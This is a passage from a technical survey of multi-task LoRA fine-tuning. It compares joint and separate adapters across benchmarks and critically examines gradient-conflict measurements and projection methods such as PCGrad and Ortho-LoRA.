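| Yang, Muhtar and colleagues | MPT-7B | 8 GLUE tasks | 87.29 | 88.93 | +1.64 |
| Yang, Muhtar and colleagues | LLaMA2-7B | 8 GLUE tasks | 87.48 | 88.87 | +1.39 |
| Yang, Muhtar and colleagues | MPT-7B | 14 advertising tasks | 87.12 | 86.50 | −0.62 |
| Yang, Muhtar and colleagues | LLaMA2-7B | 14 advertising tasks | 87.14 | 87.22 | +0.08 |
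| Ban and Ji | LLaMA3-8B | 8 commonsense sets | 84.90 | 83.64 | −1.26 |
| Ban and Ji | Qwen2-7B | 8 commonsense sets | 87.27 | 85.96 | −1.31 |
| Ban and Ji | LLaMA2-7B | 8 language tasks | 63.36 | 61.67 | −1.69 |
| Ban and Ji | Qwen2-7B | 8 language tasks | 76.16 | 79.60 | +3.44 |
| Ban and Ji | uncertain | 5 mathematics sets | 68.00 | 71.38 | +3.38 |

The evidence is strongest for the commonsense loss. Ban and Ji averaged three runs, and the average score varied between runs by only 0.2 to 0.3 points, much less than the 1.3-point loss. The joint adapter did worse on seven of the eight sets with LLaMA3-8B and on six with Qwen2-7B.

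The joint adapter's most consistent win was on GLUE, where it beat the separate adapters on all eight tasks with both models. On LLaMA2-7B it also matched eight separate, fully fine-tuned copies of the model, which averaged 88.79. But the set-up favored the joint adapter. It had twice as many parameters as any one separate adapter, though only a quarter of their combined total. Each task also had its own trainable output layer, which can resolve a kind of conflict that increasing the rank cannot.

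In Yang, Muhtar and colleagues' table of advertising results, the joint adapter did worse than separate adapters on all 14 tasks with MPT-7B. With LLaMA2-7B, it did better on seven and worse on seven. These results contradict their statement that joint training consistently beat separate training on these tasks.

### When data are scarce

On GLUE, joint training mainly helped the tasks with the least data. Four of the eight tasks have fewer than 10,000 training examples each (RTE, MRPC, STS-B and CoLA). With MPT-7B, joint training raised scores on these four by 3.0 points on average, compared with 0.3 on the four larger tasks. With LLaMA2-7B, the gains were 2.2 and 0.5 points. Joint training brought little or no gain on the advertising data, which had 13 million training examples.

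Wang and colleagues' regression formula predicts this pattern, but GLUE and the advertising data differ in many other ways, so the contrast between them is only suggestive.

A second set of scores shows the same pattern for two of three models. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares adapters trained separately on two mathematics datasets (GSM8K and SVAMP) and two programming datasets (MBPP and Spider) with adapters trained on merged data, at ranks 1, 2 and 4. (The paper doesn't make entirely clear whether the merged data combined all four datasets or each pair.) On Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, merging helped at every rank on MBPP, which has 374 training examples, and on SVAMP, which has 700. On GSM8K, which has 7,473, it hurt at two of the three ranks. But on Pythia-12B, merging lowered the SVAMP score by 8 to 13 points.

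Some of these gains probably reflect failed training more than transfer. On Spider, where the model writes database queries, merging raised Mistral-7B's score at rank 4 from 9.5 to 52.5. But the separate adapters' scores on that task vary erratically, from 30 at rank 1 to 9 at rank 4, 36 at rank 8 and 21 at rank 16. Rank alone is unlikely to cause such swings, so merging may have helped mainly by making training more stable. The result is still useful for choosing between joint and separate adapters, but it isn't evidence that training on one programming task improves performance on another.

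Joint training can also hurt performance on small datasets. In Ban and Ji's commonsense experiment, scores on the smallest of the eight datasets, ARC-Challenge (difficult school science questions), fell by 1.1 points with LLaMA3-8B and 3.1 with Qwen2-7B, while scores on WinoGrande, one of the largest, held steady or rose. The larger datasets may have outweighed ARC-Challenge in the pooled data. Whether joint training helps or hurts performance on a small dataset presumably depends on how much the tasks have in common and on the mixture.

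On the eight language tasks, joint training improved six with Qwen2-7B and four with LLaMA2-7B. The LLaMA2-7B average still fell, entirely because reading comprehension dropped from 78.0 to 50.5. Across the other seven tasks, the joint adapter averaged 2.0 points higher than the separate ones. Each task has only 200 test examples, so differences of a few points on one task could be sampling noise, but the 27.5-point drop is too large for that. It may reflect severe interference or a single bad training run, and the paper reports no repeats of this experiment.

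### When tasks are related

All five mathematics sets improved under joint training, by 2.0 to 4.2 points. They consist of school-level word problems and algebra, so it is easy to see how practice on one could help with the others. Unfortunately the comparison has a flaw. Ban and Ji trained the joint adapter on an existing benchmark of about 10,000 problems with known data leakage. For the separate adapters they built new training sets, keeping the problems that they could trace to each task's original training data. The joint adapter may therefore have seen problems that none of the separate adapters saw, possibly including test questions. (They also name the model inconsistently, as LLaMA2-7B in one place and as LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2-7B in another.)

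*ProBel* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct jointly on five propaganda tasks, ranging from deciding whether a text contains propaganda to marking the exact words. The joint model matched or beat models fine-tuned on one task in most settings, but did slightly worse at marking the words. Training only on marking words weakened the yes-or-no judgment, and training only on classification left the model unable to find where a propaganda passage begins and ends. The tasks seem to complement one another because each kind of label supplies something the other lacks.

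*Unified Semantic Modeling Framework for Large-Scale Job Understanding at LinkedIn* (2026) describes a move from separate adapters to shared ones. LinkedIn's engineers first trained one adapter for each attribute of a job posting, so that adding an attribute could not harm performance on the existing ones. As the number of attributes grew, the adapters became hard to maintain, so the engineers trained shared adapters for groups of attributes. They report that performance on each task held up.

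Tasks that look alike do not always help one another. The eight commonsense sets all ask short questions about everyday knowledge or school science, and the 14 advertising tasks all ask the same question about different products, yet joint training hurt 7B and 8B models most consistently on these two groups. It helped on GLUE, which mixes grammar, sentiment and paraphrase. Similarity of subject is therefore a poor guide by itself to whether joint training will help. According to the theory, the result depends on whether the tasks need compatible changes to the weights, and one can't tell that from reading the questions.

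### Adding unrelated tasks to a shared component

The experiments so far compare training on all the tasks together with training on each task alone, so they don't show how harm grows as more tasks are added. An August 2026 test by Li and colleagues comes closer to showing this. In their method, a cloud provider trains a shared component of rank 16 on several public datasets and then freezes it. Each customer then trains a very small adapter (rank 4 or less) on top, using their own data. Li and colleagues trained the shared component on two, four or six tasks, starting with mathematics and then adding code and language. They then tuned small adapters for the two mathematics datasets.

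| Tasks in the shared component | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46.65 | 74.17 |
| 4 | 44.03 | 72.33 |
| 6 | 43.92 | 70.0 |

These scores measure how well the shared component works as a starting point for further tuning, not how well one finished adapter handles two, four or six tasks. The second stage trains on the tested task, so it can repair some of the damage from the first, and a joint adapter without the second stage might have lost more. But the small adapter can only add to a frozen component, so some of the loss may arise because that component is hard to correct.

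The decline is steady but not large compared with the likely noise. The SVAMP test has 240 questions, so the full drop of 4.17 points amounts to ten questions, and chance alone would typically move the score by about three points. On the 1,069 questions of GSM8K, chance would typically move the score by about 1.5 points, and the full drop was 2.73. Nearly all of that drop appeared when the mixture went from two tasks to four, and adding the last two tasks lowered the score by only 0.11 points. Every added task also came from another domain, so the effect of more tasks can't be separated from the effect of more domains. Four more mathematics datasets might have raised the scores.

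### Does full fine-tuning suffer less from mixed data?

Many papers on LoRA start from the idea that full fine-tuning copes better with varied data, which sounds plausible because full fine-tuning has no limit on rank. An often-cited source is a figure by Tian, Shi and colleagues in *HydraLoRA* (2024), which shows the gap between full and parameter-efficient fine-tuning widening as the training data become more heterogeneous. The figure appears to be a sketch of a hypothesis, although the text describes it as revealing a disparity. Its axes are labelled "Corpus Heterogeneity" and "Performance" but have no values, and neither the caption nor the accompanying text identifies a model, a dataset or a way of measuring heterogeneity.

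Tian and colleagues report no full fine-tuning result for their experiment with mixed tasks. They did compare full fine-tuning with LoRA on LLaMA2-7B, but with one domain at a time, so those scores don't show how the two methods compare on mixed tasks. After general instruction tuning, full fine-tuning scored 49.9 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and LoRA scored 46.6 at rank 32. On GSM8K, the scores were 25.7 and 20.7.

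A gap between the methods on mixed data would prove little by itself, because LoRA can trail without any mixing. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) compared them on conversations that follow multi-step procedures, using Qwen3-8B. Full fine-tuning won on every criterion for customer support and for insurance claims, each with its own training data, and raising LoRA's rank from 32 to 128 barely narrowed the gap. To show that mixing hurts LoRA more, one needs four scores: joint and separate training under each method. The question is then whether

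$$(\text{separate}-\text{joint})_{\text{LoRA}} \;>\; (\text{separate}-\text{joint})_{\text{full}}.$$

*LoRA-Diffusion* (Khazrak, Nejad and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for full fine-tuning and LoRA after both joint and separate training. The experiments used a small diffusion language model, which produces text by repeatedly filling in masked words, and three GLUE tasks with five random seeds. After joint training, full fine-tuning and LoRA scored practically the same, at 95.80 and 95.98. The joint scores can't be compared directly with the separate ones, because the joint scores come from a pooled validation set and the separate scores are given task by task. If we weight the separate scores by the usual sizes of the validation sets, full fine-tuning loses about 2.2 points from mixing and LoRA about 1.4, which is the reverse of the common claim that LoRA loses more.

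That estimate deserves little trust, because the separately trained full models scored 100 percent on QNLI, a task on which Yang, Muhtar and colleagues' fully fine-tuned 7B models reached 95.5 to 96.9 percent. A model with 138 million parameters is unlikely to be that much better, so the measure (whether the model fills in a masked answer word correctly) probably isn't equivalent to ordinary accuracy. The experiment does show that the adapter's design can matter a great deal. Bottleneck adapters, an older design that adds small layers to the network, averaged only 49.2 after joint training, and one of the five runs collapsed.

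*Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (Sawada and Goyal, November 2026) compared LoRA with direct training of the same layers in Qwen2.5-0.5B, using a mixture of mathematics, Czech–English translation and instructions in Hausa. The paper reports perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. LoRA fitted the training mixture better (4.77 against 5.64). Direct training did better on held-out mathematics (1.82 against 1.93) and preserved more of the model's earlier ability on Wikipedia text (16.6 against 19.6) and code (3.6 against 5.8).

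Neither method is better overall, and the experiment doesn't test the effect of low rank. The adapter had rank 896, the largest possible for those layers, so it could represent any change that direct training could make, and it had more trainable parameters than the matrices it adjusted. The differences must come from how the two methods train or from chance, which is possible because the direct-training result comes from a single run. The experiment included no models trained on one domain alone, so we can't tell from the scores how much of either method's error came from mixing domains.

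## Measurements of gradients and weights during training

Test scores can show that a joint adapter does worse than separate ones, but not whether conflicting gradients are the reason. To find out, several groups have recorded the tasks' gradients during training or compared the adapters' weights afterwards. The tasks' gradients sometimes point in opposing directions, but the measurements depend heavily on how the researchers computed them, and some of the most striking results are weaker evidence of conflict than they seem.

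### How to measure conflict

Ordinary training computes only the gradient of the summed loss, so measuring conflict between tasks requires a separate gradient for each task. At a chosen point in training, researchers run a separate batch from each task through the model and store its gradient for $A$ and $B$, keeping the weights fixed throughout. The conflict rate is the share of task pairs (ten for five tasks) whose gradients have a negative cosine.

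The measured cosine between two tasks' gradients depends strongly on how many examples each gradient is averaged over. Suppose the tasks' true average gradients have equal lengths and a cosine of −0.5, and the random part of a single example's gradient has 99 times the squared length of the average. Cosines between single examples will average about −0.005, because the random parts lengthen both gradients without changing their dot product on average. With 100 examples per gradient, the cosine will be about −0.25. A cosine near zero may therefore mean that the tasks are unrelated or that the batches were small.

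Chance alone produces a conflict rate of 50 percent, and the rate counts a cosine of −0.01 the same as one of −0.9.

Averaging over time can hide conflict too. *Frequency Switching Mechanism for Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (2026) averages the cosines within each epoch and interprets values near zero as a sign of reduced interference. But the average is also zero if the cosine between two tasks is +0.5 for half the epoch and −0.5 for the other half.

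Tasks can oppose each other strongly enough for it to show in the gradients of single examples. *HY-WU (Part I)* (2026) reports gradients for one LoRA module on 60 image-editing tasks, with 200 examples per task. Examples of the same task mostly had aligned gradients, while examples from different tasks often did not. For one pair of tasks, the cosines averaged about −0.30, but the paper uses that pair as an illustration, so it is probably not typical.

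Conflict rates from different papers are often not comparable, because the researchers measured conflict between different things. Ban and Ji studied designs with several heads and found more conflicts when the heads shared $A$ than when they shared $B$, but they compared the heads' contributions to one gradient, which can conflict on an example even if there is only one task. *LoRA on the Go* (Lee, Das and colleagues, 2025) reports a negative cosine in about 16 percent of pairs, but these were pairs of outputs from separately trained adapters, and included only adapters that the method had picked as relevant to the same input.

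### Five domains in one adapter

The most relevant measurements for a language model trained on mixed data come from Zhang and colleagues (July 2026), who trained a rank-8 joint adapter on equal shares of knowledge, mathematics, code, reasoning and medicine, using Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They found that 41 percent of domain pairs were in conflict. The five domains form only ten pairs, so a single measurement would give a multiple of 10 percent, and the 41 percent must be an average over several checkpoints, layers or runs.

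A conflict rate of 41 percent is lower than the 50 percent expected from unrelated gradients. Zhang and colleagues don't report how negative the cosines were or how many examples they used for each gradient. They also give no scores for separate adapters on their own domains, so readers can't tell whether the conflicts led to negative transfer.

They measured transfer more directly by forking the training run. They copied the run at a checkpoint, added a fixed amount of data from one domain, and recorded how accuracy on another domain changed. Mathematics and reasoning helped each other, while code and knowledge interfered mildly. The paper elsewhere calls this test leave-one-out retraining, which is a different experiment. Retraining without code would show what code contributed over the whole run, whereas a fork shows the effect of a little more code at one moment, in an adapter that has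 already learned from all five domains. The description also doesn't mention a control copy given the same amount of extra training on the ordinary mixture, so some of the change in accuracy could come from training longer.

Forking is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues looked for a cheaper signal that needs no correct answers. For each domain $k$ they set aside 256 unlabeled examples and averaged the model's internal representations of them. They computed this average again after every round of 100 training steps. If $\delta_k$ is the shift in domain $k$'s average over one round, the affinity of two domains is

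$$A_{kj}=\cos(\delta_k,\delta_j).$$

(This $A$ has nothing to do with the adapter's $A$ matrix.) The affinities in the last round on Qwen-2.5-7B were as follows.

| | Knowledge | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | – | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Mathematics | 0.10 | – | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Code | −0.30 | 0.20 | – | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| Reasoning | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | – | 0.15 |
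| Medicine | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.15 | – |

Across pairs of domains and checkpoints, affinity had a correlation of 0.94 with the transfer measured by forking, and the two had the same sign for 88 percent of pairs. This is impressive for a score that needs only forward passes, and Zhang and colleagues used affinity in a controller that adjusts the data mixture. But the data points are repeated measurements of the same few pairs, so they are weaker evidence about new domains than the same number of independent measurements would be.

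### What the affinity score leaves open

The affinity score doesn't show which domain caused the harm. Both shifts come from the same round of training on all five domains, so $\delta_{\text{code}}$ is the effect of the whole mixture on code examples, not of the code data. Suppose the mathematics data cause nearly all the movement in some round, pushing the average for code one way and the average for knowledge the other way. The affinity of code and knowledge will then be close to −1, even though neither domain's data affected the other, and reducing the share of code would not help knowledge. The forking test is better at identifying a cause because it changes the amount of data from one domain at a time.

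Opposite shifts need not be harmful, either, because code examples may need their representations to move one way and knowledge examples the other.

The affinity score is also symmetric, because the cosine of two shifts is the same in either order, so it can't predict whether transfer is stronger in one direction than the other. For example, training on mathematics may help with medical questions more than medical training helps with mathematics.

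All of this is consistent with the correlation of 0.94. Domains whose representations move together may well rely on similar features, which would make the score a useful predictor even though it can't identify causes.

### Single matrices and whole blocks

*Scalable Multi-Task Low-Rank Model Adaptation* (ICLR 2026) reports cosines between the LoRA gradients of different tasks on LLaMA2-7B. The researchers split Dolly-15k, a collection of instructions with answers, into 16 clusters of similar instructions and treated each cluster as a task. They then drew two tasks and one example from each, computed the cosine between the two gradients, and repeated this 5,000 times.

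With LoRA on the query and value matrices, the mean cosine was −0.054 (standard deviation 0.201). With adapters that run alongside a whole attention or feed-forward block, it was −0.013 (standard deviation 0.169). The paper calls this a 76 percent reduction in gradient conflict. That figure is correct for the means, but both means are small compared with the standard deviations. If the cosines are roughly normally distributed, the share of negative ones fell only from about 61 to 53 percent.

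The difference is small but probably not due to sampling error, since 5,000 draws estimate each mean to within about 0.003. It is hard to interpret without the cosines between examples of the same task, which might also be near zero. After training on these tasks, accuracy was higher with the block adapters (43.9 percent against 41.6, with equal numbers of parameters). However, moving the adapter changes what it can compute as well as its gradients, so the gain may not be due to less conflict.

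A second measurement, in the paper's appendix, gave very different results. It used nine groups of tasks from another dataset, 30 examples per task, and only the gradients for $B$. The mean cosine was 0.579 with adapters on single matrices and 0.540 with adapters on blocks, so on average the tasks agreed in both designs. The appendix describes the lower value as less conflict, although the main text treats a higher value as less conflict. By the usual definition, the tasks in the appendix just agreed slightly less when the adapters were on blocks. The cosine fell most in some late layers (from 0.752 to 0.392 in layer 24) and rose in a few early layers.

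Using more examples would explain why these cosines are further from zero, but noise alone would not turn a negative average into a strongly positive one, so the different data or the restriction to $B$ must account for some of the change. A single average cosine for "LoRA on mixed tasks" would not mean much.

The paper also lists a conflict score for averaging the outputs of the task adapters, which rises from 6.7 percent with 5 tasks to 97.9 percent with 15 on a set of aerial images. It defines the score as an average of gradient cosines, but all ten published values match the relative drop in accuracy from a single adapter to the averaged ones, to within 0.2 percentage points. With 15 tasks, accuracy falls from 94.5 to 2.0 percent, a relative drop of 97.9 percent. If the researchers computed the score from accuracy, it can't serve as evidence that gradient conflict caused the drop.

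### Which parts of the update do tasks share?

The same paper reports that the strongest fifth of the singular components account for 89 percent of the alignment between tasks, and the weakest half for 3 percent. The researchers took a trained model with a separate $B$ matrix for each task and split every $B$ into singular components, each with an output direction $u$ and a strength $\sigma$. They then compared the strongest component of one task with the strongest of another, the second strongest with the second strongest, and so on. They concluded that tasks share knowledge in their strong components, and that a method for keeping tasks apart should mainly act on the weak ones.

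The way they measured alignment could produce this result by itself. For each pair of tasks $i$ and $j$, the measure adds up

$$\sigma_{i,k}\,\sigma_{j,k}\,\lvert\cos(u_{i,k},u_{j,k})\rvert$$

over the components $k$ in a band and divides by their number. Strong components thus count for more even if their directions agree no better than those of weak ones.

The published figures allow a rough check. The top fifth of the components holds 54 percent of the total strength, the next 30 percent holds 24 percent, and the bottom half holds 22 percent, so the average strengths in the three bands are in the ratio 2.7 to 0.8 to 0.44. If the strengths within each band were equal and the directions agreed equally well in every band, the alignment scores would be proportional to the squares of these numbers, or 7.29, 0.64 and 0.19. These are 90, 8 and 2 percent of their sum, almost exactly the shares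 the paper reports. The strong components may be more alike across tasks, but the reported 89 percent isn't evidence that they are.

The measure also ignores signs. If one task requires adding a direction to the output and another requires subtracting it for the same input, the measure counts the two components as perfectly aligned. High alignment can therefore mean either that tasks share knowledge or that they directly oppose each other.

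### Two things a cosine cannot show

The gradients of two tasks can have a negative cosine even when the same weights minimize both losses. For example, two tasks could have the losses $x^2$ and $(x+y)^2$, where $x$ and $y$ are the model's parameters. At the point (1, −3), the gradients are (2, 0) and (−4, −4). Their dot product is −8 and their cosine is about −0.71, which is a severe conflict by the standards of the measurements above. Yet both losses are zero at the origin. Gradient descent on the sum, with small enough steps, at first raises the first loss and then brings both to zero. The gradients conflict only on the way to this shared minimum, and a researcher who measures the conflict halfway through training can't tell whether it will last.

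The second problem is specific to adapters. One can write the same update with different matrices, since

$$BA=(BR)(R^{-1}A)$$

for any invertible $r\times r$ matrix $R$. Let the rank be 2 and the layer have a single input, so that $A$ consists of two numbers, and suppose two tasks' gradients for $A$ are (1, 1) and (1, −2). Their dot product is −1, so the tasks conflict. Now take $R=\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, which halves the first number in $A$ and doubles the first column of $B$. By the chain rule, the gradients for the new $A$ are (2, 1) and (2, −2), with a dot product of +2. The conflict is gone, although the adapter computes the same function and both tasks have the same loss as before.

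Both cosines are correct. A small gradient step on $A$ has different effects in the two versions, because changing the first number in $A$ matters more when the first column of $B$ is larger. The cosine therefore depends on how the adapter is written as well as on the tasks. A different initialization scale for $A$, or a higher learning rate for $B$, could change the amount of conflict measured between the same tasks in two papers. The gradient with respect to the full matrix $W$ doesn't depend on $R$, so reporting its cosine as well would help in comparing papers.

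Du, He and Feng (2026), in *What Should Federated LoRA Share?*, raise the same objection to comparing the trained matrices of different adapters. They study federated learning, in which several parties train on their own data and exchange only parameters. Instead of comparing $A$ with $A$, they compare

$$BA\,\Sigma^{1/2},$$

where $\Sigma$ describes the layer's inputs, as in the theory of rank. This product is the same for every choice of $R$, and it gives little weight to directions that the inputs rarely use.

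They applied this measure to GPT-2 adapters, each trained to judge either sentiment or tense in one kind of review, film or product. On average, the main direction of the update was more similar between adapters that shared only a task than between adapters that shared only a kind of review. All the adapters were closely aligned in early layers, but the two tasks diverged in deeper layers. Like the GLUE and commonsense results, this suggests that similarity of subject is a poor guide to what tasks need. However, these adapters were trained separately, and the measure doesn't show whether joint training would have hurt them.

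### When tasks have different inputs

Mathematics problems and patient records have no examples in common, so a negative cosine between their gradients is hard to interpret. The gradients may differ because the tasks are different or because the texts are. Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, studied this with networks that predict properties of molecules. When two properties had labels for the same molecules, the gradient cosines agreed well with how strongly the properties were correlated. As they reduced the overlap between the sets of molecules, this agreement weakened, and below about 30 percent overlap it was no better than noise.

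Zhang and Cheng conclude that gradients from separate examples carry no information about how tasks are related. This is too strong, because two random halves of a large mathematics dataset would have nearly identical average gradients despite sharing no examples. Zhang and Cheng also attribute half of the decline to their reference correlations, which became less reliable as fewer molecules had both labels. The 30 percent threshold is therefore unlikely to apply to text.

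Whether a conflict comes from the tasks or from the texts matters little for predicting harm, since a step that raises the other task's loss does so either way. In the same study, gradient similarity correlated at 0.71 with the benefit of training two tasks together. Pairs with a cosine above 0.05 gained 2.3 percent on average, and pairs below 0.02 lost 1.8 percent. The study used small networks trained in full rather than adapters, but the result suggests that negative transfer can occur even when the cosine is slightly positive, so zero is not a natural threshold for predicting harm.

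### Does overlap grow with rank?

Another approach compares the directions that finished adapters use. Das and Roy (2026), in *Safe Context Switching for Agents in the Wild*, trained adapters one after another on tasks such as mathematics, following instructions and answering truthfully. They measured the overlap between two adapters as the Frobenius norm of $B_i^\top B_j$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and found that the overlap rose with rank. They call this a capacity paradox, because people usually expect a larger adapter to be more robust.

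Much of the rise in overlap may come from the measure, which Das and Roy don't divide by rank. If the columns of each $B$ are perpendicular and have length 1, as their definition requires, two random adapters of rank $r$ in a layer with $d$ outputs have an overlap of about $r/\sqrt d$. For 4096 outputs, that is 0.125 at rank 8 and 1.0 at rank 64. Das and Roy report an overlap of about 1.29 at rank 64, where complete overlap would be 8. Their adapters therefore seem to share only a few percent of their directions, which is somewhat more than random adapters would.

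Overlap between adapters isn't necessarily bad, because adapters for related tasks overlap more, and these are also the tasks for which one would hope for positive transfer. *LoRASpace* (2026) reports that 48 adapters trained on related language tasks needed only 474 dimensions, although their ranks added up to 768. That was about 30 percent fewer than a matched random collection needed. Another 48 adapters, from a collection chosen for its diversity, needed 368 of 384 dimensions, no fewer than chance would predict.

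Das and Roy's result need not conflict with the finding of Yang and colleagues that a joint adapter's average score on three GLUE tasks rose steadily from rank 4 to rank 32, because the two experiments trained adapters differently. When adapters train one after another, as in Das and Roy's experiment, the earlier ones stay fixed, and a later one that writes to the same directions can disturb what they do. In a joint adapter, all the tasks update the same $B$ throughout training, so a higher rank can make room for directions that the tasks don't share.

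Even in sequential training, the effect of rank seems to depend on the tasks. Steele found that rank hardly matters when the tasks' directions are far apart, but suggests that higher rank increases forgetting when the directions are similar, as in instruction tuning. On image tasks whose directions were already about 60 degrees apart, a method that pushes adapters toward perpendicular directions reduced forgetting only from 13.5 to 12.9, a change well within the variation between runs.

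## Experiments that remove conflicting gradients

If conflicting gradients cause interference, changing them before each update should reduce it. One method, gradient projection, raised a joint adapter's average score on GLUE by more than a point. But in fully trained networks, a well-tuned weighted sum of the losses works about as well, and there is little evidence on whether this also holds for adapters.

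### Projecting one gradient away from another

Yu and colleagues call their method PCGrad, short for projecting conflicting gradients. At each step it computes a separate gradient for every task. If $g_i\cdot g_j<0$, it removes the part of $g_i$ that points against $g_j$:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i-\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\,g_j.$$

The result is perpendicular to $g_j$, so, to first order, a step along it leaves task $j$'s loss unchanged. Gradients that don't conflict stay as they are.

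For example, let $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(-1,1)$. Their dot product is −1 and their sum is (0, 1). A step against this sum with learning rate $\eta$ lowers task 2's loss by $\eta$, but to first order task 1 makes no progress. Projecting each gradient away from the other gives

$$g_1'=(1,0)+\tfrac12(-1,1)=(0.5,\,0.5),\qquad g_2'=(-1,1)+(1,0)=(0,\,1).$$

The new sum is (0.5, 1.5). A step in the opposite direction lowers task 1's loss by $0.5\eta$ and task 2's by $\eta$.

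With more than two tasks, PCGrad repeats the projection for each of the other tasks in random order. The order matters because projecting away from a third task's gradient can bring back a conflict with the second task.

In the example, task 1 gains without slowing task 2 only because the new step is longer (1.58 instead of 1). When shrunk to the original length, the step lowers task 1's loss by $0.32\eta$ and task 2's by only $0.63\eta$, so task 2 improves less than it did before. Comparing steps of equal length is more realistic for adapters, because the Adam optimizer largely ignores the overall size of the gradient.

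The projected sum is also just a different weighting of the original gradients, since $(0.5,1.5)=2g_1+1.5g_2$. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, prove that PCGrad always amounts to reweighting the task losses at each step. For two conflicting tasks the weights work out to

$$w_i=1+\lvert\cos\phi\rvert\,\frac{\lVert g_j\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert},$$

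so the task with the shorter gradient gets the larger weight. If the two gradients are equally long, the weights are equal, and projection lengthens the step without changing its direction.

PCGrad has limited convergence guarantees. Yu and colleagues prove that with two tasks and convex losses, which have no false minima, it converges either to the minimum of the summed loss or to a point where the gradients are exactly opposite. In the plus-and-minus example, where one output $m$ should be +1 for one task and −1 for the other, the gradients are exactly opposite whenever $m$ is between −1 and +1. Projection reduces both gradients to zero, so training stops wherever it enters that range, while training on the plain sum continues to the best compromise at $m = 0$. Yu and colleagues reply that noise makes exactly opposite gradients unlikely in practice, which is reasonable for a network with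 many parameters.

They also give conditions under which a single PCGrad step is sure to reach a loss at least as low as a plain step does. The curvature must be high, the learning rate large enough, and the cosine must satisfy

$$\cos\phi\ \le\ -\frac{2\lVert g_1\rVert\lVert g_2\rVert}{\lVert g_1\rVert^2+\lVert g_2\rVert^2}.$$

For the theorem to apply at a cosine of −0.71, as in the example, one gradient must be at least 2.4 times as long as the other. At −0.054, the average one group measured between the gradients of single examples on LLaMA2-7B, it must be about 37 times as long. PCGrad can help outside these conditions, but the theorem gives little reason to expect much benefit when conflicts are mild.

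In the first experiments, PCGrad learned all ten simulated robot-arm tasks, while ordinary joint training learned fewer than half. Yu and colleagues also tested two variants, one that applied only PCGrad's change to the update's length and one that applied only its change to the update's direction. Both did worse than the full method, and the length-only variant did much worse, so they concluded that direction matters.

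### Balancing the sizes of gradients

GradNorm changes the sizes of the task gradients and leaves their directions alone. Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, adjust the loss weights during training so that all tasks learn at similar rates. If $r_i$ is the fraction of task $i$'s initial loss that remains, divided by the average of this fraction over all tasks, the target length of its weighted gradient is

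$$\bar G\, r_i^{\,\alpha},$$

where $\bar G$ is the average length and $\alpha$ sets how strongly to favor the slower tasks. Suppose one task still has 80 percent of its initial loss and another has 40 percent. With $\alpha=1$, GradNorm aims to make the first task's gradient twice as long as the second's. It needs these lengths for only one shared layer, so in their experiments it added about 5 percent to the training time.

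On a set of indoor photographs with three tasks, GradNorm did better than equal weights on all three. But fixed weights derived from GradNorm did about as well, and slightly better on two tasks. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from finding a good set of weights rather than from changing them at every step.

### Projection inside a low-rank adapter

Yang and colleagues adapted PCGrad to LoRA under the name Ortho-LoRA. It projects each task's gradient for $A$ only against the other tasks' gradients for $A$, and does the same for $B$. (Their equation 4 divides by the squared length of $g_i$, which generally doesn't make the result perpendicular to $g_j$. Their algorithm correctly divides by that of $g_j$.)

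Yang and colleagues expect Ortho-LoRA to preserve useful transfer between tasks because it projects the gradients for $A$ and $B$ separately. If two tasks' gradients agree on $A$ and conflict on $B$, Ortho-LoRA changes only those for $B$. Yang and colleagues suggest that projecting $A$ and $B$ together as one long vector could lose some of this transfer.

With two tasks, the algebra suggests a different advantage, which is that separate projection catches conflicts in one matrix that agreement in the other would hide. Let the gradients for $B$ be (1, 0) and (−1, 1) as before, and let both tasks have the gradient (1, 1) for $A$. The dot product is −1 on $B$ and +2 on $A$, or +1 overall, so ordinary PCGrad would leave both gradients unchanged, while Ortho-LoRA would correct $B$. This seems to be the main advantage because, if the overall dot product were negative, ordinary PCGrad would already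 strengthen the part on which the tasks agree by adding a positive multiple of each task's gradient to the other's.

The printed algorithm also differs from PCGrad because it uses gradients it has already changed. In the worked example, if task 1 goes first, its gradient becomes (0.5, 0.5), which no longer conflicts with task 2's. The sum is then (−0.5, 1.5), and the step raises task 1's loss by $0.5\eta$. If task 2 goes first, the sum is (1, 1) and task 2 makes no progress. The random order evens this out over many steps. The code may not follow the printed version.

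On the three GLUE tasks, Ortho-LoRA averaged 89.6 at rank 8, compared with 88.4 for plain joint training and 89.9 for separate adapters. According to the paper's results table, it recovered 1.2 of the 1.5 points that joint training lost, or 80 percent, but the abstract reports 95 percent. Training took 1.4 times as long, although the scores peaked two epochs earlier.

| Rank | Plain joint | Ortho-LoRA | Gain | Share of the gap to separate rank-8 adapters |
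|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87.8 | 89.1 | 1.3 | 62% |
| 8 | 88.4 | 89.6 | 1.2 | 80% |
| 16 | 88.9 | 89.8 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 32 | 89.2 | 89.9 | 0.7 | 100% |

Projection gives a larger gain at low rank, but plain joint training also leaves more room for improvement there. As a share of the gap to the separate adapters, the benefit of projection rises with rank. Yang and colleagues take the larger gain as a sign that the bottleneck is most severe at low rank, but these scores don't show that low rank makes conflict worse. Projection at rank 4 nearly matches plain training at rank 32 with an eighth of the parameters, which is useful when storage is limited.

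Why projection helped is less clear. All three tasks improved, by 1.1 to 1.4 points. Shifting weight from one task to another would normally help some tasks and hurt others, so either projection led to a solution that no weighting could reach, or the plain joint adapter was poorly tuned. The paper's experiments can't distinguish these explanations because they used one learning rate and didn't compare Ortho-LoRA with tuned task weights, GradNorm or ordinary PCGrad.

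### The case for a plain weighted sum

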